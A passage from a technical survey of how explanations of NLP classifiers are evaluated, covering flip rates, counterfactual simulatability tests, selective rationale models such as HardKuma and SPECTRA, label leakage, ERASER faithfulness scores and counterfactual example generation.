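$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,C(x_n) \neq C(G(x_n, z_n))\,\big]$$

where $C(x_n)$ is the classifier's output on text $x_n$, $z_n$ is the rationale, and $G$ is an editing program that blanks out the words in the rationale and fills the gaps. The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 otherwise. The editing program also receives the label that the new text should have. If the rationale of a negative review is "terrible" and "pure trash", the program has to fill those gaps so that the review becomes positive.

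The communication success rate from the previous section compares the classifier's output with a student's answer, whereas the flip rate compares two outputs of the classifier. The flip rate therefore measures how the classifier's output changes when a program edits certain words. This is useful to know and takes little compute, but the flip rate doesn't measure what anyone has learned from the rationale.

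Treviso and colleagues interpret a high flip rate as a sign that the rationale "focuses on the highly contrastive parts of the input". But a longer rationale can also raise the flip rate, because it gives the program more text to rewrite. If the rationale covers the whole review, the program can write a new one. In the paper's tests of the editing program on IMDB, an independent classifier gave the edited review the intended label 76% of the time when the program could rewrite 30% of the words, and 93% of the time when it could rewrite 50%.

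The editing program has also learned what positive reviews look like. If the rationale for "The film was long" is "long", the program can replace it with "superb" and flip the output, however little "long" contributed to the original prediction. A missing flip is also ambiguous, because the program may have written a bland replacement, or words outside the rationale may have led the classifier to the same label.

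Having the program rewrite the same number of random words would separate some of these effects, but the definition doesn't include this baseline. Comparing rationales of the same length, rewritten by the same program, is safer than relying on the raw percentage.

### Three rationales, three sets of scores

The measurements can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Suppose a review contains "great", "acting" and "moving", so the three-word classifier labels it positive, and the simulator receives one of the rationales below. The words in each rationale are enough on their own to produce the positive output. For the editing test, the target is "negative". The changed-input test uses the seven other combinations of the three words. For the flip rate, the program replaces the rationale's words with words that the classifier ignores.

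| Rationale | Rule the simulator infers | Editing test | Changed-input test | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moving" | Positive only if "moving" occurs | Deletes "moving" and fails | 6 of 7 right | No |
| "great", "moving" | Positive if either word occurs | Deletes both and succeeds | 6 of 7 right | Yes |
| "great", "acting", "moving" | Positive only if all three occur | Deletes "great" and fails | 3 of 7 right | Yes |

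The one-word rationale "moving" and the two-word rationale "great", "moving" score the same on the changed-input test, but only the two-word rationale leads the simulator to an edit that works. Highlighting all three words produces a flip, but this simulator then infers a rule that fails on most of the changed inputs. Another simulator might infer a different rule from the same highlighted words and score differently on the first two tests. The flip rate would stay the same because it doesn't depend on what the simulator infers.

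### Which changes to test

The changed-input scores in this table depend on which of the seven combinations the tester used. If the tester had deleted only one word at a time, the output would have stayed positive in all three cases. A simulator who had learned nothing and always answered "positive" would then have scored three out of three, and one who believed that only "moving" matters would have scored two out of three.

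Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for making such small changes, because changing one thing at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together. They also object to changes that make no sense. When they used an existing method to alter one concept at a time in medical records, it moved a breast cancer patient from her sixties to her thirties but kept the statement that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. In an employee's record, it turned an entry-level worker into an executive who still earned less than $3,000 a month.

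Hase and Bansal admit that their altered reviews often had wording that no real reviewer would use. They defend this by saying that the classifier will produce some output for any input, and that they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who expects strange inputs, but a user's score on text like "vibrant with devoid events" is weak evidence of how well they could predict the classifier's output on real reviews.

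A change can also make the new input too different from the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird, at 2 grams, is heavier than a pea, at 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but the simulator also needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong prediction may come from missing knowledge about dollar bills rather than a bad explanation.

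Chen, Zhong and colleagues recognized this difficulty. They told simulators to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to fill gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes for every question would take too long. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, the simulator should infer that the model will answer "yes" for pigs. A model that doesn't believe pigs are omnivores will answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but the test will still count this against the explanation.

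Chen, Zhong and colleagues had language models write the new questions, then dropped those for which the explanation implied no answer. On StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, they kept between 53% and 59% of the questions written by GPT models. People disagreed about what an explanation implies. After reading one that compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some thought they could infer how the model would answer whether turtles outlive sharks, while others pointed out that it gave no lifespan for either animal. The precision score is the share of correct predictions on the remaining questions, so it doesn't penalise an explanation for the questions it leaves open. Chen, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that results depend on which questions the generator writes, and they want users and developers to choose the kinds that matter to them.

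Mayne and colleagues instead take changed inputs from real data. For each record, they look for others in the same dataset that differ in at most two features, and they make sure the set contains a mix of true labels. The changes are therefore realistic and small enough to be relevant, and they can involve two features at once. When they raised the maximum distance from one feature to three and then five, the normalised gain from one model's explanations fell each time, as one would expect if an explanation mostly describes the model's behaviour near the input it explains.

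However, real records preserve the correlations that let a false explanation predict well, and only artificial records can break them. Real neighbours are better for testing how well explanations work in ordinary use, but a tester who suspects that an explanation omits something that affects the output also needs some artificial changes.

The kind of task may matter as much as the distance. On records about patients, employees and the like, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped for all 18 models they tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied a changed-input test to unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. After training to explain their own behaviour, models made confident, specific claims about what would change it, but many were wrong. These explanations helped weak simulators and harmed strong ones. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks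 may explain why its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues.

### Seven kinds of changed question

In a January 2026 study, Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and varied the counterfactual inputs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B answered questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by giving a justification afterwards. Hong and Roth then paired each question with seven kinds of follow-up.

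Each of the three models wrote one kind, using a prompt from Chen, Zhong and colleagues that asked for a question whose answer the writer could "confidently guess" from the model's answer to the original. The other four kinds came from pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. They altered an assumption behind the question with an "if" clause, replaced a key term with a synonym or broader term, changed a word of degree, such as "all" to "some", or added one or two relevant facts. With an "if" clause, for example, a question about whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan became one about what would happen if sea level were 4,000 metres higher.

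The simulators were two language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. The table gives GPT-4.1's gain, in percentage points, from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, and the accuracy of people who predicted GPT-4's answers. The second column shows how often the explained model gave the same answer to the follow-up as to the original question.

| Follow-up question | Same answer as original | Stronger simulator's gain | People without explanations | People with explanations |
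|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 20.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 48% | 14.9 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 48% | 18.0 | 58% | 58% |
| "If" clause | 47% | 18.6 | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced term | 60% | 15.1 | 76% | 80% |
| Changed degree | 60% | 23.4 | 82% | 84% |
| Added facts | 65% | 1.0 | 76% | 82% |

The same explanations and simulator thus produced gains of 1 to 23 points, depending on the follow-up. Follow-ups that added facts left little room for improvement, because the stronger simulator already predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers to them without explanations.

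Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger one's by about 0.15, averaged over the three explained models and all seven kinds of question. Step-by-step reasoning was no better than justification after the fact. In Hong and Roth's June study, where the follow-up was another question about the same passage, step-by-step reasoning gave gains of 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 for justification after the fact. The two studies also used different datasets and mostly different models, so the follow-up questions may not be the only reason their results differ.

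The January gains look larger than they are because Hong and Roth counted it as a wrong answer when a simulator declined to guess. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy from 48% to 81%. But the share of questions it answered rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had answered the questions it declined by coin toss, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33. The same correction cuts the stronger simulator's gain on these questions from 15 points to 7. Hase and Bansal's rule that participants must answer every item prevents this problem.

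Some of the published figures also contradict the scoring rule. In one row, the weaker simulator answers 69.8% of the questions but gets 72.7% of all questions right, which is impossible if declining counts as wrong. This row covers replaced terms, one of the question types that Hong and Roth rank highest for the weaker simulator, so that ranking is less secure than the general finding that the follow-up questions matter.

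Hong and Roth also measured how often simulators repeated the explained model's original answer, which they call anchoring. Explanations generally reduced anchoring, and where GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, the share of repeated answers fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. Hong and Roth treat this as a benefit, but repeating an answer is a mistake only if the model's answer changes. On questions with added facts, a simulator who always repeated the original answer would be right 65% of the time. A simulator who abandons a wrong answer after reading the reasoning behind it may be switching to the true answer, which is not necessarily what the model will give next. Only the simulators' accuracy on these cases could show whether switching helped.

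The human results are much weaker than the simulators'. Hong and Roth recruited 28 students, who had to predict GPT-4's answers to all seven kinds of follow-up for 50 original questions, with no option to decline. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% in the round without explanations to 63.4% in the round with them, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth call this improvement modest, and it could easily be due to chance or practice. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale between the two rounds. The language model simulators were poor substitutes for these participants, giving the same yes/no answer only about 60% of the time.

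The participants' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. A participant who had read that a national programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils could apply this directly to a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't cover. For example, GPT-4's explanation for why Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace bowling pins was that they have the wrong shape and weight and would be damaged. In the follow-up, the Oscars had been modified to meet the size, shape and weight specifications, which removed two of the objections and left the participant to guess how much the third one mattered. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded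 from it that the model would judge police work dangerous.

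## Selective rationales: how they are extracted and what they show

A selective rationale comes from a classifier made of two neural networks, a design that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). One network, the selector, takes the whole text and selects which words to keep. The other, the predictor, receives only those words and outputs the label. The kept words are the rationale, so the explanation is part of how the classifier works and doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards.

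Lei and colleagues tried the design on beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's look, smell and other aspects from 0 to 5 stars. One reviewer gave five stars for look, and the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" is a suitable rationale for that rating. The reviewer's comments about the aroma belong to the rationale for a different rating.

### A mask over the words

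For a text $x$ of $n$ words, the selector draws a mask $z$, which has a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it hides:

$$z \sim \text{sel}(x), \quad z_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \hat y = \text{pred}(z \odot x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each word's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) by its mask value, so a hidden word's vector becomes all zeros.

Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. Lei and colleagues trained both networks only on reviews and their ratings, by minimising a cost with three terms:

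$$\text{cost}(z) = \|\hat y - y\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes every word kept, since otherwise the selector could keep the whole text and the model would be an ordinary classifier. The third penalizes every switch between keeping and hiding words, which discourages scattered selections. The masks 0 1 1 0 0 and 0 1 0 1 0 both keep two words, but the first switches twice and the second four times, so the first has the smaller third term. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights of the two penalties.

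In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which sentences dealt with which aspect. When the model kept 14% of the words to predict the rating for look, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about look. Picking the words with the highest attention weights gave 80.6%. This is evidence that the rationales are plausible, meaning that the selector found passages a person would also point to, but it doesn't show how the predictor used them.

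### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the selector's parameters almost always leaves the mask, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

Lei and colleagues therefore minimised the average cost over all the masks that the selector might draw. This average does change smoothly, because a small change in the selector makes some masks slightly more probable. But it is impossible to compute directly. The beer reviews average about 145 words, and a text of that length has more than $10^{43}$ possible masks. A method called REINFORCE gets around this by rewriting the gradient:

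$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it. In effect, the training program draws several masks, computes the loss for each, and makes those with lower losses more probable relative to those with higher losses. The estimate is noisy because each loss is computed for a whole mask and doesn't show which word was responsible.

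Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no choice with a number that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also fall in between. For each word, the selector sets the shape of a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. The program draws a number $k$ from it, stretches the range slightly and cuts off the ends:

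$$h = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; -0.1 + 1.2k)\big)$$

If $k$ is 0.05, the stretched value is −0.04, which becomes 0, and the word is dropped. If $k$ is 0.95, the value is 1.04, which becomes 1. If $k$ is 0.5, the word passes at half strength. The draw can be written as a smooth function of the selector's settings and a random number that doesn't depend on them, so ordinary gradients reach the selector. Bastings and colleagues call this distribution HardKuma. There is a formula for the expected share of words it keeps, so the training program can adjust the length penalty until that share reaches a target. When 7% of the words were kept for the palate rating, 89.8% of the kept words came from the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for their own version of the 2016 model.

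Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, removed the random draw altogether. Their selector gives each word a score $s_t$, and an optimisation step then finds the best mask under a length budget:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^n} \; \sum_t s_t z_t + \sum_t r_t z_t z_{t+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t z_t \le Bn$$

The numbers $r_t \ge 0$ reward keeping neighbouring words, and $B$ is the share of the text that the mask may keep. The squared term makes the solution suitable for training with gradients, while still leaving many weights at exactly 0. The solver comes from *LP-SparseMAP* (Niculae and Martins, 2020). The same text always produces the same mask, and the user sets the length directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it.

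With a budget of 20%, the weights for a 200-word review add up to at most 40. Treviso and colleagues, who built CREST on SPECTRA, describe the budget as a cap on the number of words, which is exactly right only if every weight is 0 or 1, because 50 words at weight 0.8 also add up to 40. When the weights are fractional, a plain list of highlighted words also leaves out how strongly each one reached the predictor.

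Guerreiro and Martins compared the three approaches over five training runs each. The F1 scores below are out of 100, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. For highlights, F1 combines the share of the model's selected words that people also marked and the share of people's marked words that the model selected.

| Training method | Classification, hotel reviews | Match with people's highlights, beer | Match with people's highlights, hotels |
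|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 66 (62–69) | 19 (13–30) | 16 (12–30) |
| HardKuma | 90 (88–92) | 37 (0–90) | 52 (37–57) |
| SPECTRA | 91 (90–92) | 61 (56–68) | 37 (34–40) |

SPECTRA was the most stable, though HardKuma matched people's highlights better on hotels. HardKuma's range of 0 to 90 on beer should worry anyone who plans to train one model and trust its rationales. In some runs it kept no words. The REINFORCE models tended to keep either everything or nothing, so Guerreiro and Martins had to cut their rationales to a fixed length. The figures above come from keeping the highest-scoring words. Keeping one unbroken passage instead raised the beer match to 35 but lowered the hotel classification score to 62.

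Part of the difficulty remains whichever method is used. The predictor learns only from what the selector keeps, and the selector learns only from how well the predictor does, so at the start of training each depends on the other while both are untrained. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and argues that it affects small models most. It proposes training a small model partly on the selections and predictions of a larger one.

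### What the design guarantees

Changing a hidden word can't change the output as long as the selector still produces the same mask, because the predictor's input is then identical. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.

If the change makes the selector keep different words, however, the output can change, and a reader can't tell this from the original rationale. The selector is an ordinary neural network that reads the whole text, and the rationale doesn't explain how the selector chose those words.

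Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate the gap with an invented review of a film about the history of Iran. The reviewer found the film interesting but was disappointed that it was short. Suppose that "Iran" correlates with negative labels in the training data even more reliably than "disappointed" does, and that the selector has learned from human highlights, which never include country names. The selector may then keep "disappointed" only in reviews where it has already inferred a negative label from "Iran". The predictor receives "disappointed" and outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the output, although "Iran" was never highlighted. Someone given only the rationale would get this item wrong in a changed-input test.

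Feature attributions lack even the narrow guarantee. LIME and SHAP assign their scores after the classifier has processed every word, so a word with a low score may still have affected the output. But they work on an existing classifier, whereas a selective rationale requires training a new one, which is often less accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg compared the published error rates of selective-rationale models with those of similar models that read the full text. The 2016 design made 22% more errors on IMDB and 160% more on a smaller set of film reviews. HardKuma made no more errors on one sentiment task but about three times as many on AG News.

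Free-text rationales also differ from selective ones because they can add information that isn't in the input, while a selective rationale can only leave information out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides the systems that write free-text rationales into three designs: those that predict first and then explain, those that explain first and infer the label from the explanation, and those that produce both together. Only the explain-first design resembles a selector and predictor, and its explanation may still include claims that the input doesn't support.

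### Scoring a rationale by keeping it and by deleting it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together seven datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for each label, along with two scores for faithfulness. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class $j$ on text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

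Suppose a classifier gives the full review a 0.95 probability of being negative. It gives 0.90 when it sees only the rationale, "terrible" and "pure trash", and 0.40 when those words are deleted from the review. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. A high comprehensiveness score is also good, because it means the prediction depended on the deleted words.

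Sufficiency in this sense is weaker than logical sufficiency, which requires the output to stay the same whatever the other words are.

Comprehensiveness is already a counterfactual measure, since it depends on what the classifier would have output without these words. DeYoung and colleagues call the shortened texts "contrast examples". Unlike in counterfactual examples, nothing replaces the deleted words and the label doesn't have to change. If the deletion had lowered the probability of the negative label from 0.95 to 0.60, the score would be 0.35 and the label would still be negative.

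For attributions, which score every word, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the resulting drops in the model's confidence to get a comprehensiveness score. On film reviews, this score was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. Yet attention agreed better with people's highlights than LIME did, so it was more plausible but less faithful by this measure. For selective rationales, they reported only agreement with people, because they regarded such rationales as faithful by construction.

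These scores are still used, for example to evaluate SHAP and LIME in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026). But they are easy to inflate because they depend on how a classifier behaves on fragments that no user would submit. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an added step that detects whether the test has cut up an input. With this step, the comprehensiveness of random highlights on a dataset of medical trial reports rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classification score stayed at 58.2. Comparing explanations of the same unmodified classifier is safer than comparing classifiers whose developers knew how they would be scored.

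### Selections that encode the label

Because the selector reads the whole text, it can predict the label itself and encode it for the predictor. The code can be like the one Pruthi and colleagues described, in which the position of the highlighted word reveals the output. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) named this problem degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a selector as leaking the label if, given the selected words, knowing that the selector chose them changes the probability of the label. For example, a full stop is not evidence that a review is positive, but if a selector keeps full stops only in positive reviews, anyone who knows this can infer the label from a selected full stop.

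Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code when they trained the 2016 model to give very short rationales for ratings of a beer's look. The model mostly picked colours. For a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept "dark-brown/black color". Since most of these reviews begin with the colour, the selector could reserve some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones.

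Their clearest evidence came from telling the selector which label a full-text classifier would predict. With 10% of the words kept, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the 87.6% that a model reached on full reviews, but the share of kept words that people had also marked fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. One would expect this if the selector were passing on the label through its choice of words.

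They add a third network, trained to predict the label from the hidden words. The selector is penalized unless this network does worse than the predictor by a set margin. A code now triggers this penalty, because it leaves all the real evidence among the hidden words. With the penalty, the selector that was given the predicted label reached 86.2% accuracy, and people had marked 85.7% of the words it selected.

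Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in three kinds of model by training a separate network to guess the model's output from the mask alone, without any words. On IMDB, where chance is 50%, the network guessed 69% of outputs correctly for the 2016 design. It guessed 54% correctly for FRESH, a method that trains the selector and predictor separately. Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlighted text also predicted the 2016 model's output better than the same counts from the full text (58% against 51%). These results show that the masks contain information about the label, but not that the predictor uses it.

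In a proposed alternative called predict-select-verify, the predictor first labels the full text, the selector then picks words, and a check confirms that the predictor gives the same label to those words alone. The selector can't influence the prediction because it has already been made, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But this order gives up the guarantee that the predictor saw only the selected words. Those words support the output, but other words may have supported it too.

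Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a selector can create misleading patterns even when the data contain none. They had a selector keep a random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little information about the rating. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the selection process, but the predictor trained on fragments also did much worse on reviews outside the training set, which is consistent with simple memorisation.

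Liu and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They trained an attacker to pick words from each review that would make the predictor output the wrong label, and it often succeeded against the standard design. Some of these successes may have come from real complaints in positive reviews and real praise in negative ones. They then trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. The attack's success rate fell to about 50%, and the match with people's highlights improved in all nine beer-review comparisons, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. Each text comparison used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise.

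*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes degeneration and the selection of meaningless words as continuing failures in pre-trained language models. With about 10% of the words kept, the best match with people's highlights for look in experiments by Liu and colleagues was 57.8 with an older recurrent network and 33.6 with BERT, a pre-trained model. The two experiments followed different earlier set-ups, so the choice of network may not account for the whole gap.

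### Words that merely go with the label

A selector can also pick words that predict the label in the training data without being the reason for it. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a positive rating for a beer's smell, where the right rationale is the passage about smell. People who like how a beer smells usually also like its taste and rate it highly overall, so the passages about taste and the overall verdict may predict the smell rating just as well. When they do, training that rewards only accuracy and brevity does not favor the passage about smell.

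To test this, Chang and colleagues planted commas and full stops in IMDB reviews. In one half of the training data the punctuation matched the label 90% of the time, and in the other half 70%. The 2016 design included the planted punctuation in its rationale for 78% of test reviews. Its accuracy was 72.3% on the test reviews, which mostly reversed the pattern, and 78.9% on validation reviews where the punctuation was uninformative.

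Whether this is a bad explanation depends on what the reader wants explained. If the predictor relies on commas, a highlighted comma correctly shows what it does and would help a simulator predict its mistakes. Chang and colleagues accept that such rationales may be faithful, but object that they don't explain why the review deserves its label.

Chang and colleagues' remedy relies on accidental correlations tending to vary between groups of data, which they call environments. In their example, a true cause of the label and a side effect of it each match the label 90% of the time. In a second environment, the cause is present in 60% of cases instead of 50%. The cause still predicts the label with 90% reliability, but the side effect is now right 92.6% of the time when present and 86.7% when absent. The method therefore trains two predictors on the same rationale, only one of which also receives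 the environment each text came from. If that information improves prediction, the rationale contains something whose relationship to the label varies between environments, and the selector is penalized.

The new model never selected the planted punctuation and classified 87.1% of test reviews correctly. On reviews rated for appearance, with 20 words kept, the match with people's highlights rose from 12.3 to 53.5. The method needs training data in which the misleading correlation varies between groups, because it won't detect one that is equally strong in every group.

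Yu and colleagues' penalty also works against the remedy for codes. Planted punctuation left among the hidden words would help the third network predict the label, so the penalty pushes the selector to include it in the rationale. Chang and colleagues therefore left the model trained with this penalty out of the punctuation test. On the look ratings with 20 words kept, that model had the highest accuracy of the three (82.6%), but its match with people's highlights was only 14.5.

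Small models seem prone to a similar mistake. In an example from *Learn from A Rationalist*, a small model misclassified a film review because the reviewer had criticised a television adaptation. After learning from a larger model's rationales, it classified the review correctly.

### One good selection can hide another

Many texts give the same evidence twice. If a review calls a film "terrible" and later "pure trash", either phrase may be enough for the predictor, and the length penalty favours dropping one. If the selector keeps only "terrible", deleting that word from the review may leave the output unchanged, as with "moving" in the three-word classifier, but here because the selector then keeps "pure trash" instead. The rationale correctly shows what the predictor received, but it is misleading about which changes to the review would alter the output.

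Yu and colleagues measured how much evidence selectors leave out of the rationale. In beer reviews about look alone, a predictor got 81.4% right from the words that the 2016 design kept, and a separate network trained on the hidden words got 74.6%. Adding the penalty for informative hidden words reduced the second figure only to 73.2%. The penalty made a bigger difference for the selector that knew the predicted label, reducing accuracy from the hidden words from 85.8% to 73.6%. Two people who saw only the hidden words still guessed the rating correctly 63.5% of the time with the 2016 design and 58.0% with the label-aware selector trained with the penalty. The penalty is therefore better at preventing codes than at bringing all the evidence into the rationale.

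*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) attributes part of the problem to diminishing returns under the usual training criterion, maximum mutual information (MMI), which favours the words that best predict the label. Once a rationale contains some of the evidence, adding the rest barely improves the prediction, so training barely rewards including it. The paper's alternative selects words by how strongly the network's internal representation responds to them, measured by the length of the representation vector, without using the final output.

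Many selections of words can support the same output, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest looking for words that explain why the model chose one class over a particular alternative. This gives a reason to choose between selections, but it doesn't reveal every selection that supports the output.

A rationale can also be built to meet the usual conditions and still not satisfy the people who need it. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies two extraction methods to decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. One of them, MaRC, fits a mask to each text under Yu and colleagues' requirements that a rationale be sufficient, comprehensive and compact. Legal experts disagreed with the extracted rationales. Their disagreement doesn't show whether the extraction went wrong or the classifier relies on passages that a lawyer would consider irrelevant.

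## Counterfactual examples: how they are generated and what they show

A counterfactual example is an edited input with a different label, but "label" can mean either the true label, which a careful reader would give, or the classifier's output. An edit that changes the true label shows what makes a review positive or negative. To explain a classifier, an edit has to change the classifier's output.

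### True label or prediction

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and changing no more than necessary. One worker changed a sports film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 to 8 out of 10. The workers edited without reference to any classifier. Kaushik and colleagues later tested a recurrent network, which classified 79.3% of the original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. The true label differed within every pair, so the network must have given both versions the same output in at least 23.6% of pairs.

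In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write similar edits for ten datasets. They kept models out of the process so that the edits would not reflect a particular model's quirks. That makes sense for testing whether a model has learned the task, but someone who wants an explanation of the model is looking for those quirks.

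An edit can change a classifier's output without changing how most readers would judge the text. In an example from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020), a review praises a film's characters and "outstanding acting abilities", and ends with the rating 7/10. Changing the rating to 4/10 and leaving all the praise in place flips the classifier's output to negative, though most readers would still call the review positive. The edit shows that the classifier relies heavily on the number.

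An edit can also change a sentence's meaning without changing the classifier's output. In an example from *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021), "It is great for kids" becomes "It is scary for kids", and the classifier still outputs "positive". A reader who saw only the edited sentence, presented as a counterfactual example, would wrongly conclude that the edit had changed the classifier's output.

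Edits that change the output but not the true label are also called adversarial examples. The 4/10 edit fits this definition. Gardner and colleagues describe such examples as almost the opposite of their contrast sets. Ross and colleagues say their own edits differ from adversarial ones in purpose. Adversarial attacks are meant to find mistakes, while Ross and colleagues look for any small edit that produces the target output, whether or not that output is right.

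### The nearest input with a different output

The best-known method for finding edits that change a prediction comes from work on tabular data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain automated decisions to people without describing how the algorithm works. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

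Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the classifier's weights. Finding a counterfactual works the other way round: the weights stay fixed and a program adjusts the input. For an original input $x$ and a target output $y'$, it solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the model and $x'$ the counterfactual. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the target, and $d$ measures how far the input has moved. In practice the program solves for $x'$ again and again with a larger $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

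The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its median. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot and expensive in one that hardly varies. Using absolute differences also tends to leave most features alone. With squared differences, moving two features by one unit each costs 2, while moving one feature by two units costs 4, so the program spreads the change around. With absolute differences both options cost 2, and the program can put the whole change into the feature that affects the output most.

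They tried this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes to a student's data that would make the prediction average. With plain squared distances, the answers included a race of −0.3, although the data coded race as 0 or 1. Restricting race to those two values still produced absurd answers, such as an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. The recommended distance, with the same restriction on race, gave usable answers. For example, one student would get an average prediction with an exam score of 34.0.

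A low value of $d$ doesn't make an input realistic. Researchers who attack image classifiers use much the same search to find barely visible changes that produce a different label. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals could not yet reliably explain decisions about images. Later methods therefore replace the distance with other penalties or add penalties to it. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) say that a rejected loan applicant who follows a counterfactual's advice should end up resembling people who repaid their loans, and that the advice can't require an impossible change, such as immediately becoming older.

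But adding penalties to the search can hide a problem in the model, because a program that looks only for plausible counterfactuals may find them even if the model would also accept implausible ones. Altmeyer and colleagues instead change how the model is trained. During training, their program generates counterfactuals for the current version of the model and penalises the model when they differ from real cases in the target class. This reduced the implausibility of the counterfactuals by up to 90%. The method cannot explain a model already in use, because its counterfactuals apply to the newly trained model.

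### Masking and refilling a text

A program can't edit text in small numerical steps, as it can when it raises an exam score by 0.1, because moving "terrible" slightly towards "good" doesn't produce another word. MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, instead blanks out words and has a language model fill the gaps.

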